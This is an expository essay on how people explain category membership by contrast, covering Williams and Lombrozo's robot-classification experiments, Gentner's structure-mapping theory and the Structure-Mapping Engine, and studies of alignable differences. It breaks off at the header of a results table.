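Explainers were also better at classifying robots with feet they had never seen before. The people who described the robots mentioned feet more often, so the explainers' advantage did not come simply from paying more attention to feet. Describers tended to name the particular shape, such as a triangle, while explainers used more general words, such as "pointy", that could apply to several robots.

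Describing might have made the rule harder to find, so in a second experiment, with 240 people, the comparison group thought aloud instead. Williams and Lombrozo told everyone that they would have to classify robots later, in case the request to explain had worked only as a hint to look for a rule. Of the 120 explainers, 48 found the 100% rule, compared with 16 of the 120 who thought aloud. Each person worked on only two robots, which either both fitted the 75% rule or both broke it. Thinking aloud about exceptions helped no more than thinking aloud about ordinary cases, with eight people finding the 100% rule in each group. Among explainers, 26 of 60 found it after explaining exceptions and 22 of 60 after explaining ordinary cases. In a third experiment, explaining also worked better than free study.

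Williams and Lombrozo argue that explaining leads people to look for a broad pattern that covers each case. Breadth can't be the whole account, because "It has feet" covers every glorp, just as "It has pointy feet" does. "It has feet" fails as an explanation because drents have feet too, and participants could see the drents on the sheet. "Why is this a glorp?" therefore in effect meant "Why is this a glorp rather than a drent?", and the best answer was the one feature that separated all the glorps from all the drents. Edwards and co-authors later used the same robots to test how much of the benefit of explaining comes from comparing the two groups.

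If this reading is right, changing the drents should change how people explain the glorps. Chin-Parker and Cantelon tested this in 2017 by varying the contrasting category in a similar task. According to Besch and Gerstenberg's summary in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, people's explanations of why an item belonged to a category implicitly referred to the alternative category. The implicit foil also affected how well people learned the categories and applied them to new cases. This is the most direct evidence that people supply a foil when a question about class membership doesn't name one.

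The foil can be something other than a class the experimenter has shown. Someone who asks why cutting onions makes people cry may be comparing onions with tomatoes, which don't have that effect. Chin-Parker and Bradner (2017) argued that people infer such a contrast from the context, and found that changing the background changed the kind of explanation people gave. In earlier work, they counted how often people gave mechanistic explanations, which describe how something comes about, and teleological ones, which describe what it is for. A person could give either kind for the same event, so context can affect the kind of explanation as well as which attribute someone mentions.

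Naming an alternative does not always change people's explanations, however. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues collected the words that people marked in a text as the reason for its class, with and without a named alternative. The two sets of words agreed closely. One possible reason is that the most telling words in a short text separate its class from nearly every other. A nursing degree mentioned in a biography is a good reason to label the person a nurse, whether the alternative is a physician or a plumber. Marking words also limits people to what is in the text, so they can't respond to a new alternative by mentioning something else.

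### What people miss when they commit to one contrast

In the first experiment, people who described the robots were better than the explainers at telling the original robots from similar new ones, at least for robots that fitted the 75% rule. This difference in memory was clear only among people who had reported neither rule, which suggests that it didn't arise just because explainers found the foot rule and then ignored everything else. Explaining itself may be a poor way to take in details.

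A specific contrast can also keep people from noticing useful patterns. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* (Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2020) gives the example of explaining why Alex, as opposed to somebody else, ate the cake. An explainer looks for what distinguishes Alex from other people, and has no reason to look for what distinguishes the cake from other food. In the study, 340 adults looked for patterns that predicted an outcome imperfectly. Several dimensions were informative, so the best predictions required noticing more than one pattern. Some participants explained the outcomes by contrasting agents, like Alex, and others by contrasting the things acted on, like the cake. Committing to either contrast made it harder to discover the other patterns that predicted the outcome.

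The selectivity that makes a contrastive explanation short can therefore be a disadvantage to someone who is still learning. A student who learns to tell beagles only from foxhounds will find that height is enough, and may not notice the legs until they see a basset hound. Ignoring the other differences is much less of a problem for someone who already knows the classes and wants to know why a program chose one over another.

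### What laboratory categories can and cannot show

Medin and Thau (1992), in *Theories, Constraints, and Cognition*, point out that any experiment reveals some aspects of thinking and conceals others. A researcher who puts pigeons in a box with a lever can learn about reward schedules, but not about how pigeons navigate. Invented categories help isolate the effect of a contrast. An experimenter can keep one category, the glorps, the same, change only the contrasting category, the drents, and assign people to each version at random. People have no earlier beliefs about glorps, so such beliefs can't explain why they prefer one rule over another.

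That advantage is also a limitation, because people usually have beliefs about the classes they explain. The dormitory experiment shows how such beliefs can lead people to infer a difference that isn't there. Beliefs can also help people choose among real differences. Williams and Lombrozo cite an experiment by Chin-Parker and colleagues in which people learned about categories such as social clubs. People who explained membership relied more on features related to the type of club, and less on features that merely identified its members, than people who learned by guessing and getting feedback.

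With glorps, nobody can distinguish a feature that identifies a member from one that is the reason for membership. Pointy feet identify a glorp perfectly, but no fact about glorps makes pointy feet the reason for being one, just as a collar tag can identify a dog as a beagle without making it one. Experiments with these robots can show that people search for features that discriminate between two classes, but not whether people would prefer a less reliable feature that is closer to the reason for membership.

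The experimenters also chose which features varied and made them easy to compare. A glorp and a drent each have a body and feet in the same places, so one robot's feet obviously correspond to the other's. Many classes depend on relations instead, and the right comparison may then be hard to see. To explain why one pile of blocks is an arch and another is not, a person first has to work out which block in the second pile corresponds to the lintel in the first.

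## How structural alignment finds commonalities and differences

Someone comparing an arch with another pile of blocks can find the block that corresponds to the lintel by its role, because the other blocks hold it up. Matching by shape may pair the lintel with the wrong block. If the lintel of the arch is a wedge, and the other pile has a brick resting on two wedges, the lintel corresponds to the brick.

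In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people interpret analogies by matching the relations between objects, and that these relations determine which objects correspond. Counting shared features doesn't work for analogies. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something, and it doesn't matter whether both are cylindrical. Likewise, the proportion 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Gentner and the psychologist Arthur Markman later extended the theory to ordinary judgments of similarity and difference.

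### Describing a scene as a structure

The theory applies to descriptions made up of objects and statements about them. In Gentner's notation, a statement consists of a predicate followed by its arguments, the things it is about. An attribute has one argument, as in LARGE(x), and a relation has two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation has at least one other statement among its arguments. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x's collision with y caused y to strike z. One could describe an arch with uprights a and b and lintel c like this:

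| Type of statement | Description of the arch |
|---|---|
| Attributes | BRICK(a), BRICK(b), WEDGE(c), STAYS-UP(c) |
| Relations | SUPPORTS(a, c), SUPPORTS(b, c) |
| Higher-order relation | CAUSE[AND[SUPPORTS(a, c), SUPPORTS(b, c)], STAYS-UP(c)] |

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a computer program that implements the theory, and defines a measure of depth called order. An object has order 0, and a statement's order is one more than the highest order among its arguments. In the arch, SUPPORTS has order 1, AND order 2 and CAUSE order 3. An explanation with many steps tends to have a high order, because each step contains the one before.

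People can often describe the same fact in more than one way. "The sun is large" implicitly compares the sun with a typical star, so a logician could write it as a relation. Gentner treats it as an attribute because the typical star isn't part of the scene. She treats "the sun is larger than the planet" as a relation. She wanted the descriptions to capture how a person thinks about a scene rather than every description logic permits.

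### Which parts correspond

An alignment pairs parts of one description, the base, with parts of another, the target, under two constraints. One-to-one mapping allows each part at most one partner. Parallel connectivity requires that if two relations correspond, their arguments correspond too, in the same roles. If SUPPORTS(a, c) in the arch corresponds to SUPPORTS(p, r) in another pile, then a corresponds to p and c to r. The lintel c can't also correspond to p, even if both are wedges.

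When several alignments meet both constraints, the theory favours the one that preserves the largest and deepest connected system of relations. Gentner calls this preference systematicity. In a 1997 article, Gentner and Markman illustrate it with a conjecture by the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Kepler thought that a "motive power" travelling from the sun made the earth revolve, and he wondered whether the earth moved the moon in the same way:

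- CAUSE[TRAVEL(motive power, sun, earth), REVOLVE-AROUND(earth, sun)]
- CAUSE[TRAVEL(motive power, earth, moon), REVOLVE-AROUND(moon, earth)]

The earth appears in both statements, so one could match it with itself. One could also match objects by role:

| | Matching by role | Matching the earth with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Partner of the sun | Earth | None |
| Partner of the earth | Moon | Earth |
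| Relations preserved | TRAVEL, REVOLVE-AROUND, CAUSE | None |

If the earth in one case is matched with the earth in the other, the TRAVEL relations can't match, because the power travels to the earth in one case and away from it in the other. The REVOLVE-AROUND relations can't match for the same reason, so CAUSE has no matched relations to connect. Systematicity therefore selects the match by role, even though this pairs the earth with a different object in each case.

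Systematicity also affects which relations people carry over. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, yet people who hear that the atom is like the solar system carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner attributes this to the difference in mass being part of a system of relations that also includes distance, attraction and revolution. If the planet were more massive, the sun would revolve around it. The difference in temperature is not connected to the other relations in this way.

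The preference for systematicity depends only on the form of the description. Gentner uses the analogy "heat is like water" to explain why a warm house cools in winter. A listener may know that a vessel contains water and has a lid, and that puncturing a vessel of water causes the water to flow out. The fact about puncturing is more useful for the explanation, and systematicity favors it because its description is more deeply nested. Gentner decided against a built-in preference for causes, which would have excluded analogies about other things. Causal knowledge is usually preferred anyway, because people tend to represent it in more deeply nested statements.

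In a 1991 experiment that Gentner and Markman describe, Clement and Gentner gave people pairs of analogous stories. The base story contained two key facts, each with its own cause, but the target story contained a counterpart to only one of the causes. When people made a prediction about the target story, they chose the key fact with the matching cause more than twice as often as the other.

Classification comes closest to what Gentner calls an abstraction, in which the base contains variables instead of particular objects. "The atom is like the solar system" is an analogy, and a listener has to ignore the sun's colour and heat. "The atom is a central-force system" puts the atom in a class. Its base contains only a central object that attracts a peripheral one, so the listener has no such details to ignore. Gentner regards analogies and general laws as two ends of a continuum.

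### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer and colleagues demonstrate their program with two kinds of flow. Water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and heat flows along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. In words, the program received these descriptions:

| Water (base) | Heat (target) |
|---|---|
| The pressure in the beaker is greater than in the vial | The coffee's temperature is greater than the ice cube's |
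| Water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe | Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube along the bar |
| The pressure difference causes the flow | |
| The beaker's diameter is greater than the vial's | |
| The water is liquid and has a flat top | The coffee is liquid and has a flat top |

The program first finds local matches by pairing each statement with any statement in the other description that has the same predicate, and then pairing their arguments. The water description uses GREATER twice, so the temperature difference in the heat description matches both the pressure difference and the diameter difference. Relations have to be identical, but pressure can match temperature because both are functions, which turn an object into a quantity. The program finds 14 local matches, some of which contradict each other. For example, water matches heat in the statements about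 flow but matches coffee in the statements about liquids.

The program then sorts the local matches into consistent clusters, each consisting of a top-level match and everything beneath it. It discards any match whose arguments don't match, and works out which objects each remaining match would pair. This example has five clusters, for pressure, diameter, flow, liquidity and flat tops.

Next, the program merges clusters into global mappings, beginning with clusters that belong to the same connected structure in the base. CAUSE connects the pressure difference to the flow of water, so their clusters merge. The diameter cluster is also consistent with the flow cluster, but nothing in the description connects diameter to flow. The diameter cluster cannot join the merged mapping either, because it matches diameter with temperature, which is already matched with pressure. The clusters for liquidity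 and flat tops merge because both match water with coffee. This leaves three global mappings, based on pressure and flow, on diameter, and on the resemblance between water and coffee.

Each mapping may produce candidate inferences, which are statements about the target that the program constructs from unmatched parts of the base. The heat description doesn't give a cause for the flow, but the pressure mapping carries over CAUSE, which gives the inference that the temperature difference causes heat to flow. If the base contains an object with no partner, the program can posit an unknown counterpart. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, compare such objects to caloric, a substance scientists once posited because they thought heat was like water. Caloric doesn't exist, which shows why such inferences need to be checked separately.

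Finally, the program scores the mappings. A match gets some support of its own, for instance for having identical predicates, and passes 80% of its score down to the matches between its arguments. Two sources of support, s and t, combine to give 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t). The pressure mapping contains eight matches:

| Water | Heat | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Flow | 0.790 |
| Greater pressure | Greater temperature | 0.650 |
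| Beaker's pressure | Coffee's temperature | 0.712 |
| Vial's pressure | Ice cube's temperature | 0.712 |
| Beaker | Coffee | 0.932 |
| Vial | Ice cube | 0.932 |
| Water | Heat | 0.632 |
| Pipe | Bar | 0.632 |
| | Total | 5.99 |

The pipe and the bar correspond only because of their roles in the flow, so their match scores 0.8 × 0.790 = 0.632. The match between the beaker and the coffee gets the same support from the flow, plus 0.8 × 0.712 = 0.570 from the match between pressure and temperature. It gets another 0.570 from the match between diameter and temperature, even though that match belongs to a rival mapping. The combined score is 1 − 0.368 × 0.430 × 0.430 = 0.932. Pairs of objects that take part in many matching relations score highest, which is how the program implements systematicity.

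In the technical-report version of *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, the diameter mapping scores 3.94 and the mapping between water and coffee scores 2.44. The program therefore ignores the most obvious resemblance in the scene, that water and coffee are both liquids.

The 1989 program constructed every possible global mapping. In the worst case, the work grew with the factorial of the number of items. As Forbus and colleagues explain, the current program starts with the highest-scoring cluster and adds others that are consistent with it, so the work grows no faster than n² log n for n items. By default, it returns at most three mappings, all scoring within 20% of the best. It uses the same rules for analogies and ordinary similarity because people don't know in advance which they will find.

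### Alignable and nonalignable differences

An alignment also divides differences into two types. An alignable difference is a difference between corresponding parts, and a nonalignable difference is a part or property of one description that has no counterpart in the other. Gentner and Markman illustrate both types with simple drawings in *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (1994). One drawing shows a circle above a square, along with a triangle, and the other shows a square above a circle. If the two ABOVE relations correspond, so do the shapes on top, and the difference between the circle and the square is alignable. The triangle is a nonalignable difference because it has no counterpart.

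Tversky's model of similarity, which compares sets of features, makes no such distinction. The features "contains a circle", "contains a square" and "has one shape above another" fit both drawings, so only the triangle tells them apart. Adding "circle on top" to one drawing's list and "square on top" to the other's would give the model two unrelated features, with nothing to show that the circle in one drawing has the same position as the square in the other.

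The same object can therefore have different alignable differences depending on what someone compares it with. Gentner and Markman's 1997 article includes a picture of a boy looking at a snake, with a dog nearby. When someone compares it with a picture of a child looking at a fish, the common structure is a child looking at a pet. The snake and the fish are an alignable difference, and the dog is a nonalignable one. When someone compares it with another picture, the commonality that stands out is one animal frightening another. Earlier sections explained such changes by how well an attribute discriminates between two classes. In structural alignment, the other object also determines which parts to compare.

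Alignable differences also seem to affect similarity more than nonalignable ones. In a 1996 experiment, Markman and Gentner showed people a picture of a man shooting an arrow at a target, along with two variations. The first added a bird to the scene. In the second, the man was shooting at the bird, and the target stood behind him. People judged the first variation more similar to the original. The target had moved only in the second variation, which could have influenced their choice, but Markman and Gentner also ran a version without that problem.

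People can show the same preference for differences that line up when they make choices. In a 1974 study by Slovic and MacPhillamy, people compared pairs of students using two test scores for each. Both students had taken the same first test but different second tests. People consistently gave more weight to the scores on the shared test.

### Finding differences between similar things

If people find differences by aligning two descriptions, differences should be easier to find between similar things, which align well. Common sense suggests the reverse, since a kitten and a magazine have more differences than a hotel and a motel. A feature-set model also predicts this reverse pattern if shared and distinctive features are independent of each other. Gentner and Markman point out that Tversky's model allows that assumption but doesn't require it.

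To test the prediction, they gave 32 students a sheet with 40 pairs of words, half similar and half dissimilar. The students had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could. They were told that they would not finish and should start with the easiest pairs. Two versions of the sheet used the same 80 words in different combinations, so words from similar pairs on one sheet appeared in dissimilar pairs on the other. On a nine-point scale, another 40 students had rated the similar pairs at 7.00 on average and the dissimilar ones at 1.67.

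A difference counted as alignable if the student gave contrasting properties, such as "a hotel is expensive; a motel is cheap", or made an explicit comparison, such as "a hotel is more expensive than a motel". It counted as nonalignable if the student only denied that one item had the other's property, as in "you read a magazine, but you do not read a kitten". Such a denial still counted as alignable if people normally think of the absence as part of the object, as with a convertible's lack of a roof.

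The students listed almost twice as many differences for similar pairs. But they might simply have found those pairs more interesting and neglected the rest, so Gentner and Markman repeated the experiment with another 48 students. Half saw 40 similar pairs and half saw 40 dissimilar ones. The table gives the average number of differences per student:

| Students | Pairs | Alignable | Nonalignable | Total |
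|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, who saw both types of pair | Similar | 8.97 | 2.47 | 11.44 |
| | Dissimilar | 3.88 | 2.00 | 5.88 |
| 48, who saw one type each | Similar | 15.63 | 2.79 | 18.42 |
| | Dissimilar | 11.54 | 2.25 | 13.79 |

The advantage shrank from 95% to 34% when students couldn't choose between types of pair. Some of the original advantage may therefore have come from working on the similar pairs first. The remaining advantage was statistically significant. Alignable differences accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain in both experiments, and the number of nonalignable differences did not change significantly.

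Gentner and Markman also checked whether students were using a simple routine that suited similar pairs, such as always comparing sizes. If so, the differences they gave for similar pairs would have been less varied than those for dissimilar pairs, but they were more varied. In the first experiment, four types of difference made up 76% of the answers for dissimilar pairs, mostly what the things were for and what category they belonged to. For similar pairs, the seven most common types, which included power source, age and temperature, made up only 62%.

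These experiments give strong evidence that people look for differences on dimensions that two things share, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. "Expensive" and "cheap" are values on a single dimension, and a model that lists each object's value on a set of dimensions could match them without representing any relations between objects. The experiments also do not test systematicity, because the word pairs did not let participants choose between a connected system and a set of isolated matches.

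According to *Spatial Alignment Facilitates Visual Comparison in Children*, similar objects are easier to align but usually yield a more concrete common structure. Distant comparisons can support broader generalisations if a child manages to align the two things. One remedy is to begin with a close comparison that draws attention to the shared relation and then move to a more distant one.

### Spotting a difference and stating it

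*What Difference Reveals About Similarity* (Sagi, Gentner and Lovett, 2012) reports four experiments on how quickly people notice that two images differ and how quickly they can state a difference. People noticed that the images differed faster when they were very dissimilar, but stated a difference faster when they were similar.

Forbus and colleagues explain how the Structure-Mapping Engine accounts for both results. If two images have little in common, the program finds few local matches and can stop there and output "different". Similar images produce many local matches, so the program has to complete the alignment before it can rule out that they are the same. Stating an alignable difference always requires a complete alignment, because the alignment determines which parts correspond. Similar images are quicker to align because most of their local matches agree and form one or two large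 clusters. Dissimilar images tend to produce many small clusters that the program has to combine in different ways and compare.

The results of the two tasks are hard to explain with a single count of differences, because a larger count would have to speed up one answer and slow down the other. Another possible explanation is that people hesitate over which of many differences to mention when two images have almost nothing in common. But the alignment account predicted the reversal from the order of its stages, and Sagi and colleagues reproduced it with the program.

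An experiment on metaphors supports the same order of stages. Wolff and Gentner asked people whether sentences such as "Some suburbs are parasites" and "Some parasites are suburbs" were comprehensible. People who had to answer within 600 milliseconds found both orders equally comprehensible, and more so than scrambled metaphors. By 1,200 milliseconds, people clearly favoured the usual order. This would be expected if people first match the two descriptions without regard to direction, and only then carry inferences from one to the other.

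### Who chooses the description?

The Structure-Mapping Engine compares only the descriptions it receives and has no knowledge of physics with which to correct them, so changing a description can change the result. It scored pressure higher than diameter because someone had written that the pressure difference caused the flow. If the description had named the diameter difference as the cause instead, the scores would have been reversed, with 5.99 for diameter and 3.94 for pressure.

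Even logically equivalent descriptions can give different results. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that a red block can be described with either an attribute, RED(block), or an equation, COLOR(block) = RED. When searching for analogies, the program ignores an isolated attribute but can match an equation. They assume that a person uses only one of these forms at a time.

In 1992, the cognitive scientists David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter criticised this approach. They argued that choosing a suitable description is the hard part of making an analogy, and that a programmer who supplies one has already solved most of the problem. In their view, people are still describing two things as they compare them, and may describe the same thing differently depending on the comparison, so a model has to handle description and comparison together.

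Gentner and Markman answer that the theory concerns how people compare the descriptions they currently have, however they arrived at them. To predict the outcome of a comparison, a researcher would need to know the person's goals and context as well as their general knowledge. This limit on the theory's scope is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can blame a failed prediction on having assumed the wrong description.

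Forbus and colleagues address the criticism more directly. They acknowledge that researchers who write descriptions by hand may, often without realising it, choose ones that give the result they want. They call this problem tailorability and think the best remedy is to use descriptions from another program or from outside the laboratory. For example, Lovett and others tested the engine on geometric puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". They copied the drawings into a sketching program, which automatically worked out relations such as one shape being above or inside another. The engine then compared the change from A to B with the change from C to each possible answer.

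When this system failed to find a good answer, it went back and tried other interpretations, such as treating a change as a rotation instead of a reflection. People also took longer on the puzzles where the system had to go back. The example counters the criticism that the engine works only on descriptions tailored to it, although people had still decided which relations the sketching program could recognise. It also supports the critics' claim that description and comparison influence each other, since the result of one comparison led the system to reinterpret the shapes.

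The criticism hardly affects the experiments on listing differences, because Gentner and Markman chose words and measured their similarity with ratings from other students, without specifying how anyone represented a hotel. It matters much more when a program uses alignment to answer a particular question. Miller's table of arthropods has a "stinger" column with the value "no" for spiders, so the stinger is an alignable difference between a spider and a bee. If the table listed only the parts that each animal has, the bee's stinger would be a nonalignable difference. A program that favoured alignable differences would then be less likely to mention the stinger, even though the animals were the same.

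## Which relations count as explanatory

A program should favour alignable differences only if they tend to explain why something belongs to a class. Gentner developed structure-mapping theory to predict how people match two descriptions, so an argument from alignment to explanation has to add to it:

| Step | Who argues for it |
|---|---|
| A contrastive answer cites a difference between things that correspond | Lipton |
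| Structural alignment determines which things correspond | Gentner, for comparison in general |
| People prefer alignments that preserve a large, deeply connected system of relations, which is often causal | Gentner |
| The differences that explain are the ones attached to that system | An inference from the rows above |

Psychologists have argued for parts of this connection. In *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task* (2019), Edwards, Williams and colleagues proposed that trying to explain why an item belongs to a category leads people to compare it with other items, and that alignment brings out similarities and differences they can use. But neither they nor Lipton uses alignment to define "corresponding" in Lipton's difference condition, so applying it there is also an inference. The last row needs the further assumption that a difference matters more when it is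 attached to the best set of matches, because systematicity ranks only sets of matches, which are things that two cases have in common.

### Finding the event that should correspond

Lipton had no principled reason why a missing invitation from Oxford helps to explain Lewis's visit to Monash, while a missing invitation from Cambridge does not. Alignment can provide one. In Gentner's notation, the actual trip contains INVITES(Monash, Lewis) and VISITS(Lewis, Monash), and the invitation is a cause of the visit. The imagined trip contains VISITS(Lewis, Oxford). If the two visits correspond, so do Monash and Oxford, and the Monash invitation would therefore correspond to INVITES(Oxford, Lewis). Cambridge has no role in either visit, so its failure to invite Lewis is irrelevant. If Oxford did invite him, the two invitations match and there is no difference to cite, as Lipton wanted.

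In the original case, though, Oxford sent no invitation. The Monash invitation therefore has no counterpart in the foil, which makes it a nonalignable difference by Gentner and Markman's definition. Alignment is still useful because it specifies what the counterpart would have been. The Structure-Mapping Engine could construct an Oxford invitation as a candidate inference by carrying the cause of the Monash visit over to the Oxford one. If someone then finds that Oxford didn't invite Lewis, the false inference identifies the difference that explains his choice.

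Lipton's examples therefore count against the rule that only alignable differences explain. They are compatible with a looser rule that a difference can explain if it is connected to parts that align.

### Absences that explain

Lipton's condition requires a cause that is present in the history of the fact and missing from the history of the foil. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, point out that people often explain a fact by citing an event that is missing from its history and present in the foil's. For example, milk goes off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. Similarly, of two brothers who go to sea, Roger gets scurvy and Giles doesn't, because only Giles has been eating fresh fruit and vegetables.

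Lavelle and colleagues amend the condition so that the difference can be either a presence or an absence in the history of the fact. They argue that explanations by absence should be very common, because one can reverse any contrastive question. "Why did Roger get scurvy when Giles stayed healthy?" and "Why did Giles stay healthy when Roger got scurvy?" concern the same difference, but the fruit is absent from the history of the fact in the first question and present in the second.

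If absences can be explanatory, too many of them seem to qualify. Clover's milk went off because Clover did not put it in the fridge, but the Queen did not put it there either. Lavelle and colleagues answer that the foil determines which absences count. Someone who asks why the milk went off has in mind an ordinary morning on which it stayed fresh because Clover put it away. The Queen has no part in that morning, so her inaction does not explain why the milk went off.

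Alignment can reproduce this answer if the ordinary morning serves as the base. The description of that morning includes Clover putting the milk away, which causes it to stay fresh. Matching Clover with Clover and the milk with the milk produces the candidate inference that Clover put the milk away today. This inference is false, so the explanation is that Clover didn't put the milk away. The base doesn't mention the Queen, so the program makes no inference about her. This account is again inferred from combining the two theories, since Lavelle and colleagues do not discuss alignment. It also depends on someone choosing a suitable morning as the base. If the base were a morning on which a flatmate put the milk away, as usual, the explanation would be that the flatmate didn't do so today.

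Nonalignable differences can thus be as explanatory as alignable ones. If a description listed only what each brother ate, a program that discarded nonalignable differences would miss that Roger ate no fruit.

### Whether explaining makes people compare

If people rely on alignment to find explanations, asking them to explain something should lead them to compare. *Effects of Explanation and Comparison on Category Learning* (Edwards, Williams and Lombrozo, 2013) tested this with 161 adults and a version of the glorp and drent robots. In this version, two rules sorted all eight robots correctly: the earlier rule about feet, and a new rule that a glorp's right antenna was longer than its left and a drent's left antenna was longer than its right. The rule about body shape and a rule about elbows and knees each sorted six of the eight.

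Some people explained why each robot was a glorp or a drent. Others listed similarities and differences between two robots of the same type, did both tasks, or wrote down their thoughts. Everyone had 640 seconds in total. Prompts to explain made people more likely to find a rule without exceptions (p < 0.001), but prompts to compare made them less likely to (p = 0.015).

Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they had compared robots. Those prompted to explain averaged 5.62, and those not prompted to explain averaged 4.69. Prompts to compare made almost no difference to this rating (5.13 with them, 5.21 without), but they reduced how much people said they had explained, from 5.49 to 4.75.

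One likely reason the comparison prompts failed is that all eight robots looked alike and stayed on the screen, so people compared them anyway. Comparing robots of the same type might also have been the wrong exercise. A second experiment with 161 people used pairs of one glorp and one drent, but these worked no better. In a third, with 193 people, those who compared all four robots of a type at once found a rule with no exceptions more often than those who compared pairs (p = 0.009).

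The first experiment in the 2019 article appears to be a reanalysis of the first one from 2013, since both recruited 217 people and their statistics are nearly identical. It therefore doesn't count as a replication, but it does report that only 8 of the 39 people who just compared pairs found a rule without exceptions. In one of the article's two new experiments, with 497 people, prompts to explain again led to more discoveries than prompts to compare. People prompted to explain also reported comparing more, but the type of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in these reports (η² = 0.009).

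The small difference may still be informative. Averaged across conditions, explainers and comparers both rated how much they compared robots of the same type at about 5.5. For comparing glorps with drents, explainers averaged 5.6 and comparers 5.1. People who reported more comparison between types were also more likely to find a rule without exceptions, whereas comparison within a type was not significantly associated with finding one. This fits the earlier suggestion that people explain why a robot is a glorp by contrasting it with drents. However, much of the gap between explainers and comparers came from one group of comparers whose instructions mentioned only pairs of the same type.

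In the last experiment, with 284 people, those prompted to explain reported comparing whole groups more than those prompted to compare or to write down their thoughts, but they did not report comparing pairs more. The odds of finding an exceptionless rule were 2.46 times as high with prompts to explain as with the neutral prompts. When Edwards and colleagues controlled for reported group comparison, the odds were still 2.09 times as high, so comparison seemed to account for only a modest part of the benefit. Even that part is uncertain, because people rated themselves after the task, and someone who had found a rule that covered every glorp might conclude that they must have compared them all.

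### Easier alignment and better explanations

In 2017, Hoyos and Gentner tested whether alignment matters by varying how easy it was to align two objects. Prompting people to compare doesn't test this, since people can compare without aligning anything well. The researchers asked 6-year-olds why a model skyscraper was strong, meaning that it kept its shape when pushed. The answer was a diagonal brace. A rectangular frame can lean over, but a diagonal divides it into triangles, which can't change shape unless a piece or a joint gives way. Young children tend to overlook diagonals, and nobody pointed out the brace to them.

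The 72 children were in four groups of 18. One group saw a single braced tower. Two groups saw a braced tower and an unbraced one, which were either very similar or had several parts that looked different. The children pushed the towers and then gave their explanations. Later they had to make a wobbly cube rigid by adding a beam, and do the same for a toy motorcycle with a square frame inside it. The fourth group did only these repairs. The table gives the number of children in each group who mentioned the brace or placed the beam diagonally:

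| Group | Mentioned the brace | Diagonal in the cube | Diagonal in the motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pair | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Less similar pair | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| One braced tower | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| No towers | Not asked | 2 | 2 |

Nine children mentioned the brace after seeing a similar pair, while those who saw only one tower mostly talked about its materials or its screws. The difference is large, but the two groups also answered different questions. The experimenter asked the children who saw one tower why the building was strong, and those who saw a pair why it was stronger than the other one. The second question named a foil, which might have improved the answers by itself.

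The two groups that saw pairs answered the same question, so comparing them is a better test of alignment. Hoyos and Gentner report a significant difference between them (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few children, gives p = 0.075 for the same counts. The similar towers also had fewer other differences that a child could mention. Four children who saw the less similar pair explained the braced tower's strength by its shape, an alignable difference that did not affect its strength. The similar pair may have helped because it was easier to align, or because it left children fewer differences to choose from once they had aligned it.

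Mentioning the brace was also a poor predictor of whether a child could use one. Of the 12 children who mentioned it, only six placed the beam diagonally in the motorcycle. The children who had seen a single tower did best on the cube, perhaps because they copied the tower from memory.

The brace also shows how a description determines whether a difference is alignable. Zheng and Gentner (2026) describe the unbraced tower as having a horizontal piece where the braced tower has a diagonal one, which makes the difference alignable, while Edwards and colleagues describe it as having no brace, which makes the difference nonalignable. The braced tower keeps its shape for the same reason under both descriptions.

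### Too many alignable differences

Even a perfect alignment can produce several differences that are irrelevant to the question. A typical glorp and a typical drent differ in colour, body shape, foot shape and antennae. These differences are all alignable because both robots have all four features, but aligning the robots gives no reason to cite the feet instead of the colour. One participant who compared two drents reported that they had different colours, antennae and foot shapes. This was true, but the participant did not mention that both robots had flat feet.

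To choose among the differences, people have to look at other members of the two categories. The colours don't vary systematically between glorps and drents, and a rule based on body shape is wrong for two of the eight robots. Of the differences listed, only feet and antennae hold for all eight. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people find a rule that fits every robot by aligning two robots, keeping what they have in common, and then aligning the result with the next robot. Repeated alignment could also help people redescribe the feet, for example by noticing that triangles and diamonds are both pointy.

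This choice fits Lombrozo's view that explainers look for broad patterns because explaining something means showing that it is an instance of one. An explainer who notices that most glorps have square bodies should therefore keep looking, because that pattern has exceptions. Looking for broad patterns can also backfire. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in 2013 that explaining can make learning worse when people can classify the items perfectly only by memorising each one.

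The robot experiments help separate this preference from comparison. In both new experiments from 2019, instructions to study a whole group of robots made people more likely to report a rule that covered only six of the eight. Prompts to explain never had this effect, and in the last experiment explainers reported such rules less often than people who wrote down their thoughts (p = 0.012). Edwards and colleagues conclude that comparing groups helps people notice patterns of any breadth, while explaining leads them to look for the broadest one. Explainers may instead have noticed the weaker rules but left them out because they had found a better one. Even then, explaining would have affected which patterns people thought worth reporting.

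### A broad cause or two familiar ones

Zheng and Gentner tested how explaining and comparing work together in three experiments with 138 children. They adapted a task by Walker, Bonawitz and Lombrozo, in which a farmer wants to know why some of his carrots are sick. Two gardens had brown soil and healthy carrots, and two had red soil and sick carrots. Each garden also had a unique feature. One garden with sick carrots had a broken sprinkler, and the other had a large tree that cast a shadow. Children could blame the red soil in both, or blame a lack of water in one and a lack of light in the other.

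The children then saw four new gardens, with the sprinkler and the tree on brown soil, and predicted which would have sick carrots. They scored a point for each prediction that agreed with the soil explanation, so guessing would give an average of 2 out of 4:

| Age | Asked to explain at the start | Opportunity to compare | Children | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
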